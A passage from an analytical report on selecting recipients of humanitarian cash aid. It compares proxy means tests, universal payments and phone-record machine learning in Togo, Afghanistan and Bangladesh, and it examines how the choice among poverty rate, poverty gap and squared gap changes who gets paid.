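welfare = sum of (income + payment)^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

with ρ set to 3. An extra dollar is then worth eight times as much to a person with half the income. Welfare was highest when the programme paid about 19% of people in Indonesia and 18% in Peru, although 33% and 28% were eligible. Both programmes did much better than universal payments. Yet even the best one missed 58% of eligible households in Indonesia and 52% in Peru, because welfare rose more when the households with the lowest scores got larger payments than when the same money was spread over more people. The administrative savings from universal payments were tiny, at 0.8% of the budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

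The African results are less favourable. On the website Economics and Poverty, Martin Ravallion reports that a basic income, or payments based on a simple demographic scorecard, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much as the proxy means tests. No method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter, even with a budget that could have ended poverty under perfect information.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from differences in budget size. Hanna and Olken studied modest programmes, such as one that paid Indonesian households about $100 a year, and spreading that money over the whole population would leave each person with very little. With a budget large enough to end poverty, a targeted payment may lift a family well above the poverty line, and the excess does not reduce poverty.

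The poverty rate also matters. The next table uses the same kind of formula. The programme pays as many households as there are poor households, and its budget is one unit for every household in the population, poor or not.

| Poverty rate | Share of poor households that the test reaches | Payment to each recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 5 units |
| 40% | 70% | 2.5 units |
| 60% | 80% | 1.7 units |

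*Calculated example, with an R² of 0.5.*

At a poverty rate of 20%, the test helps the poor more than universal aid if five units do a family at least 1.8 times as much good as one unit (1 ÷ 0.57). At 60%, 1.7 units must do at least 1.25 times as much good as one. If the benefit is proportional to the payment, targeting helps the poor more in both cases, but its advantage is much smaller when most people are poor. If one unit buys enough food to survive, the larger payment may not do enough extra good to justify leaving some families with nothing. If one unit is too small to make much difference, as WFP's evaluators concluded about some of its reduced rations, the case for targeting is strong.

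A planner who can vary the budget but not the payment has to decide how much worse it is to miss a poor household than to pay a non-poor one. In the 1,000-household example, going from 200 recipients to 400 adds 52 poor households and 148 non-poor ones. This is worth doing if missing a poor household is at least 2.8 times as bad. Going from 400 to all 1,000 adds 34 poor households and 566 non-poor ones, so the ratio would have to be almost 17. Ravallion thinks that pressure to cut spending has led officials to worry too much about payments to the non-poor, since reducing those payments saves money while reaching more of the poor costs money.

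Error rates also do not reliably predict how much a programme reduces poverty. In a study of China's urban cash programme, Ravallion found that the cities with the best targeting scores were generally not the ones where the programme came closest to eliminating extreme poverty. A city can score well by paying only a few people who are clearly poor.

Critics also object that the test treats equally poor families differently. Hanna and Olken accept this as its main drawback. They compared pairs of households within five percentiles of each other in income. Over a middle range of cut-offs, about 20% of the pairs in Peru and 30% in Indonesia had one household that would be paid and one that wouldn't. Ravallion adds that narrow targeting can erode middle-class support for a programme, so that the poor get a larger share of a smaller budget. That argument has less force for emergency aid funded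 by foreign donors, because voters in the donor countries wouldn't receive the aid however it was targeted.

An agency can also combine the approaches by choosing the neediest places and paying everyone there. In district D of the earlier example, where 80% of people are in need, this gives an inclusion error of 20% and excludes nobody in the district. The best targeted programmes in Hanna and Olken's simulations had an inclusion error of about 26% by the same definition. In district A, where 20% are in need, 80% of the money would go to people who are not in need, and a household test could save much of it. Even universal aid requires a list of residents without duplicates and a way to pay them, and Hanna and Olken point out that most people in developing countries have neither a bank account nor an address to send a cheque to.

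## Selecting people with phone records

Phone companies hold up-to-date records on millions of people whom no enumerator has visited. The records list when a subscriber called or texted, whom they contacted, how long each call lasted and which tower carried it, but not what anyone said. Richer and poorer people tend to use their phones differently, so a model can learn to estimate a subscriber's living standard from these patterns. Unlike a poverty map, this method can distinguish between richer and poorer neighbours. Togo's government used it to choose who got emergency cash in 2020, and J-PAL reports that programmes in Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo have since adapted it. Its main weakness is that it misses people without phones, who are usually poorer than people with phones.

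### From call records to a poverty score

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting*, describe how they built Togo's system. They first needed a sample of subscribers whose living standards they knew. Enumerators called 30,244 numbers in September and October 2020, and about 35% of those called completed the 40-minute interview. After the researchers removed poor-quality interviews, 8,915 remained. They gave extra weight to interviews with the kinds of subscriber who rarely answered.

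Measuring consumption over the phone wasn't feasible, so the label was each person's score on a proxy means test with 12 traits. The model therefore learned to predict an estimate of consumption. That estimate is weak in rural areas, where even a rural version of the test explained only 17% of the variation in consumption.

The researchers then calculated roughly 900 to 1,000 features for each subscriber from the two phone companies' records. These included the number of contacts, the share of calls made at night, the distance between the towers a person used, the size of mobile money payments, and the share of calls made in each of Togo's 40 prefectures. The researchers fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The model gave every subscriber in the country a score, and the programme paid those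 who had registered in the chosen areas and had an estimated consumption below $1.25 a day. Only the researchers saw the records and scores, while the government received a list of SIM cards to pay.

The scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, so they explained about 17% of its variation (0.41²). Much of the correlation came from location, since a model that used only where people made their calls reached 0.35. Spending on calls and texts had a correlation of only 0.13.

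Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same tests in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, with about 2,000 features. Correlations with an index of household assets ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. For food security, the highest correlation in any country was 0.17, so phone records explained at most 3% of the variation. An agency can use them to look for long-term poverty, but they are close to useless for finding the hungriest people in a group. In the two countries with national samples, accuracy also fell when the tests covered only rural people, as it does with satellite maps. The method doesn't need a huge survey, since accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews and slowly after that.

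### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo had no register of poor households when Covid-19 arrived, and its latest census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April 2020 the government launched a cash aid programme called Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé). People applied by dialling a code on any mobile phone and were paid through the phone, with women receiving $22.50 a month and men $20. The government decided who was eligible using the voter register, which listed each person's home area and occupation. The first phase paid about 510,000 people, mostly informal workers around the capital, Lomé, who had lost work in the lockdown.

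For the second phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor. They used satellite-based wealth estimates to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The canton averages correlated at 0.57 with consumption in a household survey, although that survey was too small to represent each canton. They then used the phone model to select recipients from the people who registered in the 100 cantons. There was enough money for 29% of them.

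The researchers simulated this choice and several alternatives on their survey data and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method would have selected. They also simulated a national programme, using an earlier household survey that measured consumption directly.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 39% | 45% |
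| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 41% | 52% |
| Proxy means test with a complete registry | no data | 63% |
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |

*Share of the poorest 29% selected. Both columns cover only people or households with an active phone.*

The comparison between 47% and 33% that Pritadrajati and others quote is accurate, but the government had also considered choosing whole prefectures, which are larger than cantons, and that would have found 39%. Part of the prefectures' advantage is artificial, because the proxy means test that defined poverty in the rural column includes a person's prefecture. The phone model may have benefited in the same way, since the share of calls made in particular prefectures was among its most important features.

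Nationally, the phone model was slightly less accurate than paying farm workers. It was also 13 points less accurate than a proxy means test with a complete registry, which Togo didn't have. The test's 63% accuracy is probably a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. By the welfare formula that Hanna and Olken used, the phone method did best of the feasible options in the rural programme but only tied with choosing by area nationally.

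The phone model also becomes less accurate as its data gets older. Among people with records from both years, a model built on current data identified 51% of the poorest, while one built entirely on data from 2018 and 2019 identified 44%, barely more than the 43% for selection by prefecture. If a government built such a system and didn't update it for two years, the system would lose almost all of its advantage over selection by prefecture.

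### The fairness tests in Togo

The researchers tested whether the method treated groups differently by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They used two measures:

- selection gap = share of the group selected − share of the group that is poor
- rank gap = (predicted rank − true rank) ÷ number of people ranked

A negative selection gap means a group gets fewer places than its poverty justifies. A rank gap far from zero means the method consistently ranks people in a group as richer or poorer than they are.

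Women were no more likely than men to lose out through a wrong score, and the researchers found no large errors against any ethnic group, religion, age group or type of household. No method treated all groups perfectly equally, and selecting people by area produced the biggest gaps between groups.

But these tests cover only the heads of the 4,171 households, out of 6,171 surveyed, that had matching phone records. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone and only 33% of women did. Neither measure counts it as an error when a woman can't register because she has no phone. Households that gave no phone number were also poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

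### Households without phones in Afghanistan

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested how results change when households missing from the phone records are counted. The Afghan government had already chosen "ultra-poor" households in 80 very poor villages for a large package of aid. Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, and officials then checked the poorest against criteria such as land, working men and child labour. The researchers tried to reproduce these choices for 535 households whose phones matched one operator's records.

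The phone model found 42% of the ultra-poor, an asset index 49%, and measured consumption 45%, but these differences are too small to be sure of. Random choice would have found 27%. Combining the three methods found 55%, so phone records contained some information that the surveys lacked.

The researchers then added households without phones, in the proportion found in the villages (16%). They measured accuracy as the probability that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking all households without phones as the poorest gave 0.68, about as good as using assets or consumption, while ranking them as the least poor gave 0.51.

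The "phoneless first" rule helped much less at the programme's actual size. Only about 5.5% of households in this sample were ultra-poor, and the simulated programme had places for the same number of households. If households without phones come first, they fill every place, a lottery decides which of them get aid, and the phone scores are never used. The programme then reaches 11% of the ultra-poor, compared with 12% when households without phones come last and 5% when recipients are chosen at random. The rule also gives people a reason to hide their phones.

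Coverage can also fail because households use other phone networks. When the researchers included these households, they had records for only about one household in six, and the phone method was no better than chance in either order.

### When the cheaper method wins

In Emily Aiken's Bangladesh study, phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52%. GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025) also reports that phone records were less accurate than proxy means tests across Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, scoring 0.61 to 0.72 on the coin-toss scale compared with 0.78 to 0.85. Community selection scored 0.58, lower than one would expect from the Indonesian experiment.

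GiveDirectly ran the Bangladesh programme in Cox's Bazar, so it has an interest in the result. Its staff surveyed 106,200 households in 200 villages, interviewed 5,000 of them in detail, and obtained records from all four phone operators for households that agreed. Selected families received $136 each through mobile money. The figures support GiveDirectly's statement that the proxy means test was more accurate than the phone method, although elsewhere in its account of the pilot it writes that the phone method matched surveys.

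The phone method can still be the better choice because screening costs money that could have gone to recipients. For the Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues used typical costs from programmes in other countries: $4.00 a household for a proxy means test and $2.20 for community selection. They estimated that scoring each additional phone user costs almost nothing, provided nobody has to visit the household to ask for consent.

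Suppose a programme has a total budget of *B* dollars for each household it screens, and screening costs *c*. If a share *p* of the payments goes to the poorest households, the amount they receive per household screened is

*p* × (*B* − *c*)

If the programme selects as many households as it counts as poorest, *p* is 0.52 for Bangladesh's proxy means test and 0.32 for phone records. With screening costs of $4 for the test and zero for phone records, the two methods deliver the same amount to the poorest when 0.52 × (*B* − 4) = 0.32 × *B*, which gives *B* = $10.40. Below that budget, the phone method delivers more. At $25, the proxy means test delivers $10.92 and the phone method $8.00. With the national accuracy rates from Togo, 63% and 50%, the break-even budget rises to about $19 because the survey improves accuracy by less.

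This calculation leaves out fixed costs, but it roughly matches GiveDirectly's threshold of $10 to $50 per household, although GiveDirectly describes this as spending on screening alone. The calculation also shows why cost matters little in a generous programme. The Afghan package was worth $1,688 per household, and a proxy means test for everyone screened would have cost about 4% of the benefits paid out.

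GiveDirectly says its phone systems take 6 to 18 months to set up, while its in-person programmes take 4 to 6 months. Once a phone system exists, it can identify recipients within days of their applying, so a country can deliver aid faster if it builds the system before a flood.

### From having a phone to being paid

An eligible person has to get through four steps to receive aid from a programme like Novissi:

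total reach = P(in the data) × P(registers | in the data) × P(selected | registers) × P(paid | selected)

Each probability applies only to eligible people who got through the previous step. Total exclusion error is one minus the product of these probabilities, so four steps that each work for 80% of the people who reach them leave out 59% of eligible people.

For Togo, Aiken and colleagues estimated the middle steps from their phone survey. Among the poorest 29% of respondents, 60% had a voter card and tried to register, 79% of those succeeded, and the model selected 61% of those who succeeded. Overall, 28.8% of this poorest group got through all these steps, compared with 16.4% of all respondents. The programme therefore favoured the poor, but it still missed about seven in ten of the poorest phone users.

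Everyone in that survey had a phone. Pritadrajati quotes the national survey's figure, which is that 15% of people lived in households without one. In rural areas, where the programme operated, 23% of households had no phone and half of individuals didn't own one. If poor people had phones at the average rural rate, about 14% of the rural poor would have got through every step up to selection, or 22% if everyone in a household with a phone could use it. The true figures are probably lower, since poorer people are less likely to have phones.

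Multiplying rates from different sources can easily lead to errors. Administrative records suggest that about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. That rate is low partly because voters without phones couldn't try, so multiplying it by the rate of phone ownership counts those voters twice.

The Togo study didn't measure the last step, whether people use the payments. Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues (2023), in *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?*, measured this in a randomised trial in three Afghan cities, where 99.75% of the women assigned to receive digital payments used them. A report could show this figure beside the 47% from Togo, although they describe different steps.

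| Published figure | What it measures | Who is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, 47% | Selection | People without phones; failures to register or to receive payment |
| Togo, 28.8% | Registration and selection | People without phones; failed payments |
| Afghan villages, 42% | Selection | Households without phones or on other networks |
| Afghan cities, 99.75% | Use of payments | Everyone who was never enrolled |

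### The limit in district D

In district D of the four-district example, 80,000 of the 100,000 residents are in need, and 30% of residents own a phone. If phone ownership is unrelated to need within the district, 24,000 of the people in need have one. A programme that can find and pay people only by phone will then miss at least 56,000 people in need (70%), even with a perfect model. If only 25% of people in need own phones, the programme can reach at most 20,000 of them. If the 24,000 phone owners in need got through registration and selection at the same rates as the poorest phone users in Togo, about 6,900 would be selected.

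The national error rates can hide this completely. Suppose everyone with a phone registers, the model identifies need perfectly, and the agency allocates its 100,000 transfers by lottery among the 113,000 phone owners in need.

| District | People in need | In need with a phone | Transfers | Share of people in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 19,000 | 16,800 | 84% |
| B | 40,000 | 34,000 | 30,100 | 75% |
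| C | 60,000 | 36,000 | 31,900 | 53% |
| D | 80,000 | 24,000 | 21,200 | 27% |

*Invented figures. Phone ownership is unrelated to need within each district.*

Inclusion error is zero and exclusion error is at its minimum of 50%, but a person in need in A is three times as likely to receive aid as one in D.

### Reaching people without phones

GiveDirectly hands out phones and free SIM cards to households that need them, shows people how to set a PIN, and sometimes works with local governments to issue the identity cards that mobile money requires. It hasn't published any measurement of how this affects exclusion. A new SIM card lets someone receive money, but it has no calling history, so a model still can't score its owner. In Togo, about 27% of the SIM cards that people registered for the rural programme hadn't been used for a call or text in the previous months, probably because people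 had bought them to apply or had used a spare. An agency that gives out SIM cards therefore needs another way to select the people who receive them.

In-person registration can supplement selection by phone records. In Malawi, GiveDirectly enrolled 35% of recipients through phone records and 65% in person, and reports that this halved the cost of enrolling each additional person compared with a fully in-person programme. Even if phone enrolment cost nothing, it would cut the average cost by only 35%, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as a cheaper in-person process. GiveDirectly doesn't report how many eligible people the combined programme missed.

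Recipients asked for both routes. When GiveDirectly interviewed 67 of them in Malawi and Kenya, most phone users liked the speed of phone-based selection, but many recipients worried that it would leave out people who had no phone or couldn't use one well. In a consent script it later tested in Malawi, GiveDirectly promises to assess people by a home visit instead if they have no phone or refuse access to their records.

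The Afghan city trial is the best evidence that personal help can make digital payment work for people with little experience of it. The 2,409 households in the trial were extremely poor and headed by women, 63% of whom had never been to school. Elected community councils chose the households without using phone records. Staff then helped each woman open an account and make a test purchase at a nearby shop. The 1,208 women in the first group received about $45 every two weeks for two months. All but three used the money, and those three had moved to another city. Development experts had predicted that only 43% of the women would manage to use it.

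The payments also reduced hunger. Recipients skipped meals on 0.76 fewer days a week than women still waiting for aid. Delivery cost 6.7 cents per dollar, including recruitment, compared with WFP's global figure of 17 cents for cash aid. Callen and colleagues say these results depended on the women living in cities, having access to basic phones, and being able to spend the money at a large network of shops with food to sell. A remote district may meet none of these conditions. The trial also didn't measure how many equally poor women the councils overlooked.

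In district D, a better model of phone records can't raise the limit above 24,000 people. If a team went in person to register and pay half of the 56,000 people in need who have no phone, the limit would rise to 52,000.

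## Choosing which measure of poverty to minimise

Agencies can estimate who is poor from poverty maps, household formulas or phone records, but before using these estimates to allocate payments, they have to decide what the payments should achieve. They could try to minimise the errors in their predictions, the share of people below the poverty line (the poverty rate), or the total amount by which those people fall short of the line (the poverty gap). They could also minimise the sum of the squared shortfalls (the squared gap), which gives more weight to deep poverty. Even with the same data and budget, this choice can determine whether the poorest person receives everything or nothing.

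### Prediction accuracy as an objective

A proxy means test minimises the average squared error of its predictions. This penalises a mistake about a rich household as heavily as the same mistake about a poor one, even though only the second affects who gets aid.

Suppose three people live on $0.50, $2.00 and $12 a day. One model predicts the two poorer people exactly but puts the richest at $9, for a squared error of 3² = 9. Another model gets the richest person right but swaps the two poorer ones, for a total squared error of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The second model has the lower squared error, but it would send the poorest person's aid to someone four times better off. Predicting the logarithm of consumption, as most proxy means tests do, fixes this example because errors are then measured in proportion to consumption.

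An average doesn't show how many people are poor, even if it is an average of log consumption. For example, there could be two groups of households that look alike within each group. Everyone in the first lives on $2.50 a day, while in the second, half live on $1.25 and half on $5. The best prediction of log consumption corresponds to $2.50 for both groups, so they get the same score. But with a poverty line of $2.15, nobody in the first group is poor and half of the second group is.

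*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proxy means test has no obvious formal link to any measure of welfare. It proposes training the system directly to minimise the poverty that remains after the payments, instead of training it to predict a target. The designer then has to choose a measure of poverty.

### Three people and 80 cents

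The World Bank's line for extreme poverty was $2.15 a day until 2025, in 2017 prices adjusted for what money buys in each country. Suppose three people live on $0.50, $1.50 and $2.00 a day, and an agency that knows these figures has $0.80 a day to give them. They fall short of the line by $1.65, $0.65 and $0.15, a total of $2.45.

| Use of the $0.80 | Poverty rate | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
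| No payments | 100% | $2.45 | 3.17 |
| $0.65 to the middle person, $0.15 to the best-off | 33% | $1.65 | 2.72 |
| All to the poorest | 100% | $1.65 | 1.17 |
| Equal shares | 67% | $1.77 | 2.06 |

*Invented figures. With equal shares, the best-off person ends up 12 cents above the line.*

To minimise the poverty rate, an agency with 80 cents to give would lift the two better-off people exactly to the poverty line and give the poorest person nothing, because even the full 80 cents wouldn't lift that person to the line. The poverty gap falls by 80 cents however the agency divides the money, as long as nobody ends up above the line, so this measure gives no reason to prefer one such division over another. The squared gap is lowest when the poorest person gets all the money, and that person still has only $1.30 a day, less than either of the others.

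All three measures belong to a family that James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984. If *z* is the poverty line and *y* is a poor person's consumption, each poor person adds (*z* − *y*)^α to the total. The poverty rate uses α = 0, so every poor person counts as 1. The poverty gap uses α = 1, and the squared gap uses α = 2.

Governments have a strong incentive to use the poverty rate, since it is the indicator for the Sustainable Development Goal on extreme poverty. By this indicator, an agency that helps the poorest first can appear to be failing. If it spent $2.40 a day to minimise the squared gap, it would raise all three people to $2.13, two cents below the line, and the poverty rate would still be 100%.

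A poverty line is a convention. Minimising the rate would make sense if something important happened at the line, for example if $2.15 were the price of a medicine that works only as a full dose. Partial payments would then cure nobody, and treating two people would be better than treating none. In 2025 the World Bank replaced the $2.15 line with one of $3.00 in 2021 prices, which added some 125 million people to the count of the extremely poor without changing anyone's life. A system that minimised the rate would have started directing payments to a different set of people.

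### When nobody knows what people consume

In practice an agency knows people's consumption only from a survey, which typically covers between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of them. For everyone else it has only observable traits. Let *Y* be a person's consumption, *X* their traits and *t*(*X*) the payment to anyone with those traits. Sahoo and colleagues state the problem as

minimise E[*L*(*Y* + *t*(*X*))] subject to E[*t*(*X*)] ≤ *B* and *t*(*X*) ≥ 0

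As before, E means "the average of". The loss function *L* scores how bad it is to live on a given amount after the payment. *B* is the budget per person in the whole population, and the last condition stops the system from taking money from people. For the poverty gap, *L* is the shortfall from the poverty line, or zero for anyone above it.

To find the best payments for the gap, take a group of people with the same traits, *x*, who all get the same payment *t*. Now add one cent to that payment. The shortfall of everyone in the group who is still poor falls by one cent, and the others' shortfall stays at zero. The group's average shortfall therefore falls by one cent times the share of its members who are still poor. In symbols,

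d/d*t* E[shortfall | *x*] = −P(*Y* < *z* − *t* | *x*)

The next cent does the most good in the group with the highest remaining poverty rate. The system keeps paying that group until its rate falls to that of the next-highest group, then pays both, and so on until the money runs out. By then every group that has received money has the same remaining rate, λ, and every group that has received nothing started at λ or below.

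This gives a formula for the payment. Let *q*(*x*) be the level of consumption that a share λ of the group falls below, known as the λ quantile. If the payment is to leave exactly that share below the line, it has to lift a person at *q*(*x*) to *z*, so

*t*(*x*) = *z* − *q*(*x*), or zero if that is negative

A larger budget means a smaller λ and larger payments. The formula also breaks the tie in the three-person example. With full information, every cent given to a poor person counted the same, but when consumption is uncertain, a cent counts for more in a group where more people are likely to be poor.

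### Herders and townspeople

Suppose a district has 100 herders, whose consumption is spread evenly between $0.15 and $2.65 a day, and 100 townspeople, spread evenly between $1.65 and $2.90. At the start, 80% of the herders and 40% of the townspeople are poor. The agency can tell the groups apart but can't tell who is poor within them. It has $175 a day to distribute.

| What the agency minimises | Paid to each herder | Paid to each townsperson | Herders still poor | Townspeople still poor | Remaining gap |
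|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | $1.25 | $0.50 | 30% | 0% | $11.25 |
| Poverty gap | $1.50 | $0.25 | 20% | 20% | $7.50 |
| Squared gap | $1.56 | $0.19 | 18% | 25% | $7.72 |

*Calculated example.*

The townspeople's incomes are closer together, so giving each person ten cents lifts 8% of them over the poverty line, compared with 4% of the herders. An agency that minimises the poverty rate therefore pays the townspeople first, until none of them is poor, and gives the herders the rest. This lowers the overall rate to 15%, compared with 20% for an agency that minimises the gap, but at the herders' expense. An agency that minimises the squared gap makes the average shortfall equal in the two groups, at about 3.9 cents a person. To do this, it must give the herders more money, because the herders who remain poor are further below the line.

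Minimising the gap also makes the higher of the two groups' poverty rates as low as possible. Getting both rates below 20% would require paying both groups more, and there is no money left. Sahoo and colleagues prove that, in general, the payments that minimise the poverty gap also minimise the highest poverty rate among all groups that the traits distinguish. An agency can therefore protect the worst-off group without knowing in advance which group that is.

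They also prove a result about fairness as budgets grow. They call a set of payments weakly equitable if a bigger budget never reduces anyone's payment, and if a group that is worse off after the payments so far gets at least as much of any extra money as a better-off group. One group counts as worse off than another only if, at every level of consumption, at least as large a share of its people fall below that level. Minimising the gap or the squared gap always meets this standard, provided that people with any given set of traits might have any level of consumption from zero up to the line. Minimising the rate fails it for some populations. The two approaches agree when the distribution of consumption has the same shape in every group, shifted up or down, and people become more common towards the line.

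The protection applies only to groups as a whole. Everyone in the group got the same amount, so the 20% of herders who are still poor after the gap-minimising payments are the ones who started out poorest. A herder who started with $0.15 now has $1.65, which is 25 cents more than under the rate-minimising plan but still 50 cents below the poverty line.

### The cost of reaching a 1% poverty rate

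Sahoo and colleagues applied the method to household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's extremely poor people live. They used between 40 and 411 traits per country that they judged an official could plausibly verify. They trained neural networks on 60% of each survey to estimate a range of quantiles, using the lopsided penalties of quantile regression. They then chose the λ that fitted the budget and tested the payments on the other 40%.

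At the time of the surveys, 12% of people in these countries were extremely poor. Cutting the rate to 1% in every country would cost $170 billion a year with payments designed to minimise the poverty gap.

| Way of paying | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information, for the same fall in the poverty gap | $31 billion |
| Minimise the gap, payments vary | $170 billion |
| Minimise the gap, one payment size per country | $243 billion |
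| Proxy means test, $2.15 a day to each person selected | about $290 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country, set country by country | about $330 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | about $900 billion |

*The last three costs are calculated from published ratios.*

Not knowing who is poor makes the programme 5.5 times as expensive as it would be with perfect information, and this ratio ranges from 2.4 to 13.6 across the 23 countries. In the district of herders and townspeople, $175 reduces the gap by only $82.50, and the rest goes to people who were never poor or lifts poor people above the poverty line. The programme still costs only 19% as much as a universal income of $2.15 a day. Costs rise steeply as the target approaches zero, because leaving nobody poor means paying each group enough to lift its poorest possible member out of poverty, and almost any group might contain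 someone with nearly nothing.

Most real programmes pay everyone the same amount, so the plan with one payment size is the useful one to compare with the proxy means test. For each possible payment size, the system ranks households by how much the payment is expected to reduce the poverty gap and pays them in that order until the money runs out. It then picks the size that leaves the smallest gap. This plan costs a little under $50 billion less than the proxy means test, and staff handle only one amount. It costs $73 billion (43%) more than the plan with varying payments.

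Training the system to minimise the poverty rate saved no money, even when the researchers judged the result by the poverty rate. In theory it should have done at least as well on that measure, but it requires an estimate of how many people in each group live at each exact level of consumption. This is harder to learn from a survey than a quantile, and the estimates were worse. With these surveys, an agency can therefore choose the fairer objective without doing worse on the headline poverty rate. This result depends on the methods and data available, and a better way of estimating the rate-minimising payments could change it.

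The main ratios look fairly stable. In an October 2025 draft covering 19 countries, Sahoo and colleagues put the cost at 5.4 times what it would be with perfect information and 21% of the cost of a universal income, though the premium for equal payments was 35%. Using the $3.00 poverty line raises the cost of the 23-country programme to $268 billion. For Togo, Sahoo and colleagues report in conference slides that using only satellite images, with no household traits, raises the cost of reaching a 1% poverty rate by 43%.

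These sums are far larger than the UN's $37 billion humanitarian appeal for 2027. The programme would cost 11% of national income in the average country and 31% in Madagascar, which is nearly three times the government's revenue there. A worldwide programme would cost an estimated $318 billion a year, or about 0.3% of world GDP, compared with the 0.21% of world GDP that the rich countries of the OECD gave in all aid in 2023.

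With a small budget, the same formula directs money only to the groups with the highest poverty rates, and each person may get very little. If the agency in the example had $25 a day instead of $175, it would give each herder 25 cents and the townspeople nothing, and 70% of the herders would still be poor. In the poverty gap, those 25 cents count as much as 25 cents anywhere else. WFP's evaluators would disagree, since they criticised rations that were spread too thinly. An agency that shares their view can set a minimum payment as one of the limits on its objective.

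### If people react to the rules

The calculation adds each payment to what a person already consumes and assumes that nothing else changes. Reviews of cash programmes mostly suggest that this underestimates the gain, since recipients tend to work and earn somewhat more. But the rules for choosing recipients may discourage formal work. Pritadrajati found that formal employment in Indonesia fell by around 8% in the first year after the later rounds of cash transfers, mainly because recipients became less likely to take formal jobs. Those rounds ranked households partly by employment status and occupation, so people near the cut-off may have feared that a registered job would make them lose future aid.

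The effect was short-lived, and Sahoo and colleagues cite an experiment, also from Indonesia, that found little sign that families changed what they bought to qualify. But their own list of traits includes the household head's occupation. An agency could leave out such traits, with some loss of accuracy, if it thinks people will turn down work to keep a low score.

### What fails in a district nobody sampled

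The proof that the worst-off group is protected holds only if the survey represents the whole population, and only for groups that the recorded traits can distinguish. Districts C and D in the four-district example have no survey. If they also have no list of residents and their traits, the system cannot pay anyone there, whichever measure of poverty it minimises.

If there is a list but no survey, the system has to rely on survey data from elsewhere, so it treats a herder in D like a surveyed herder with the same roof and the same number of children. Suppose the herders in the earlier example come from a surveyed district, and that in D, where fighting has closed the markets, herders' consumption is spread between $0.15 and $1.40. All of them are poor. The system pays them $1.50 each, the same as the surveyed herders, and records 20% as still below the line. The true figure in D is 40%,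 and bringing it down to 20% would take a payment of $1.75. The system would still report that no group has a poverty rate above 20%, which is true of the groups it has data on but not of the herders in D.

The 23-country study has gaps of this kind. Ethiopia's survey data exclude Tigray and Nigeria's exclude Borno state, both places with recent wars. The surveys probably under-represent refugees and displaced people, especially those in camps. The researchers left out Afghanistan and Somalia because they could not get reliable price conversions. Yemen's survey dates from 2014, when 20% of its people were extremely poor. The estimate for 2023 is 69%.

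These gaps in the survey data have only a small effect on the estimated total cost. Sahoo and colleagues calculate that paying $2.15 a day to every refugee and internally displaced person would raise the worldwide cost from 0.3% to 0.34% of GDP, so a donor can trust the rough cost estimate. But nobody can say that the payments protect the worst-off group, because the groups most likely to be worst off were not surveyed.

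Some groups are not measured separately even where surveyors went everywhere. The researchers left out ethnicity, religion, tribe and caste, because using them to set payments would be ethically and politically fraught. If a minority is poorer than its neighbours with the same houses and schooling, its remaining poverty rate can exceed λ. An agency could use a survey to check for this while still leaving ethnicity out of the payment formula. The researchers also used location only at levels where the survey was representative. If a survey reached every district but only some subdistricts, a hungry subdistrict would not count as a separate group.

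### Extra weight for the worst-off

An agency can also give some people priority explicitly, rather than through its choice of measure, by multiplying each group's shortfall by a weight, *w*(*x*). By the same reasoning as before, payments then continue until *w*(*x*) times the remaining poverty rate is equal in every group that receives money. If herders count double, each herder gets about $1.63 and each townsperson about $0.13, leaving poverty rates of 15% among herders and 30% among townspeople. The herders' rate is half as high because their weight is twice as large.

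This is easy to explain and to argue about in public. But it favours better-off herders over poorer townspeople, and it gives up the guarantee about the highest poverty rate, which is now the townspeople's 30%. Weighting people by the depth of their poverty avoids favouring one group by name. The squared gap does this, and so does the welfare formula Hanna and Olken used to compare cash programmes. The next table shows how much one extra cent is worth to each of the three people on $0.50, $1.50 and $2.00, counting a cent for the best-off as 1.

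| Measure | Person on $0.50 | Person on $1.50 | Person on $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap | 11 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Cubed gap | 121 | 19 | 1 |
| Hanna and Olken's formula | 64 | 2.4 | 1 |

*Calculated before any payments, with a poverty line of $2.15.*

Choosing a row of this table means deciding how much more weight the most urgent cases should get, which the principle of impartiality leaves open. Managers who find 11 too low or 121 too high can pick a power in between. It is better for them to make that choice openly than for an engineer to make it by default. All four rows are based on the assumption that a cent adds the same amount to anyone's consumption, and they don't account for whether some people would gain more from it in other ways.

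The squared gap seems the best starting point for humanitarian aid. It gives priority to the deepest need, as proportionality requires, and it always yields weakly equitable payments. However, it doesn't minimise the highest group poverty rate, and its cost is less well known because Sahoo and colleagues estimated costs only for the gap and the rate. It is also more sensitive to survey errors, because a family wrongly recorded as having almost nothing adds a very large squared gap.

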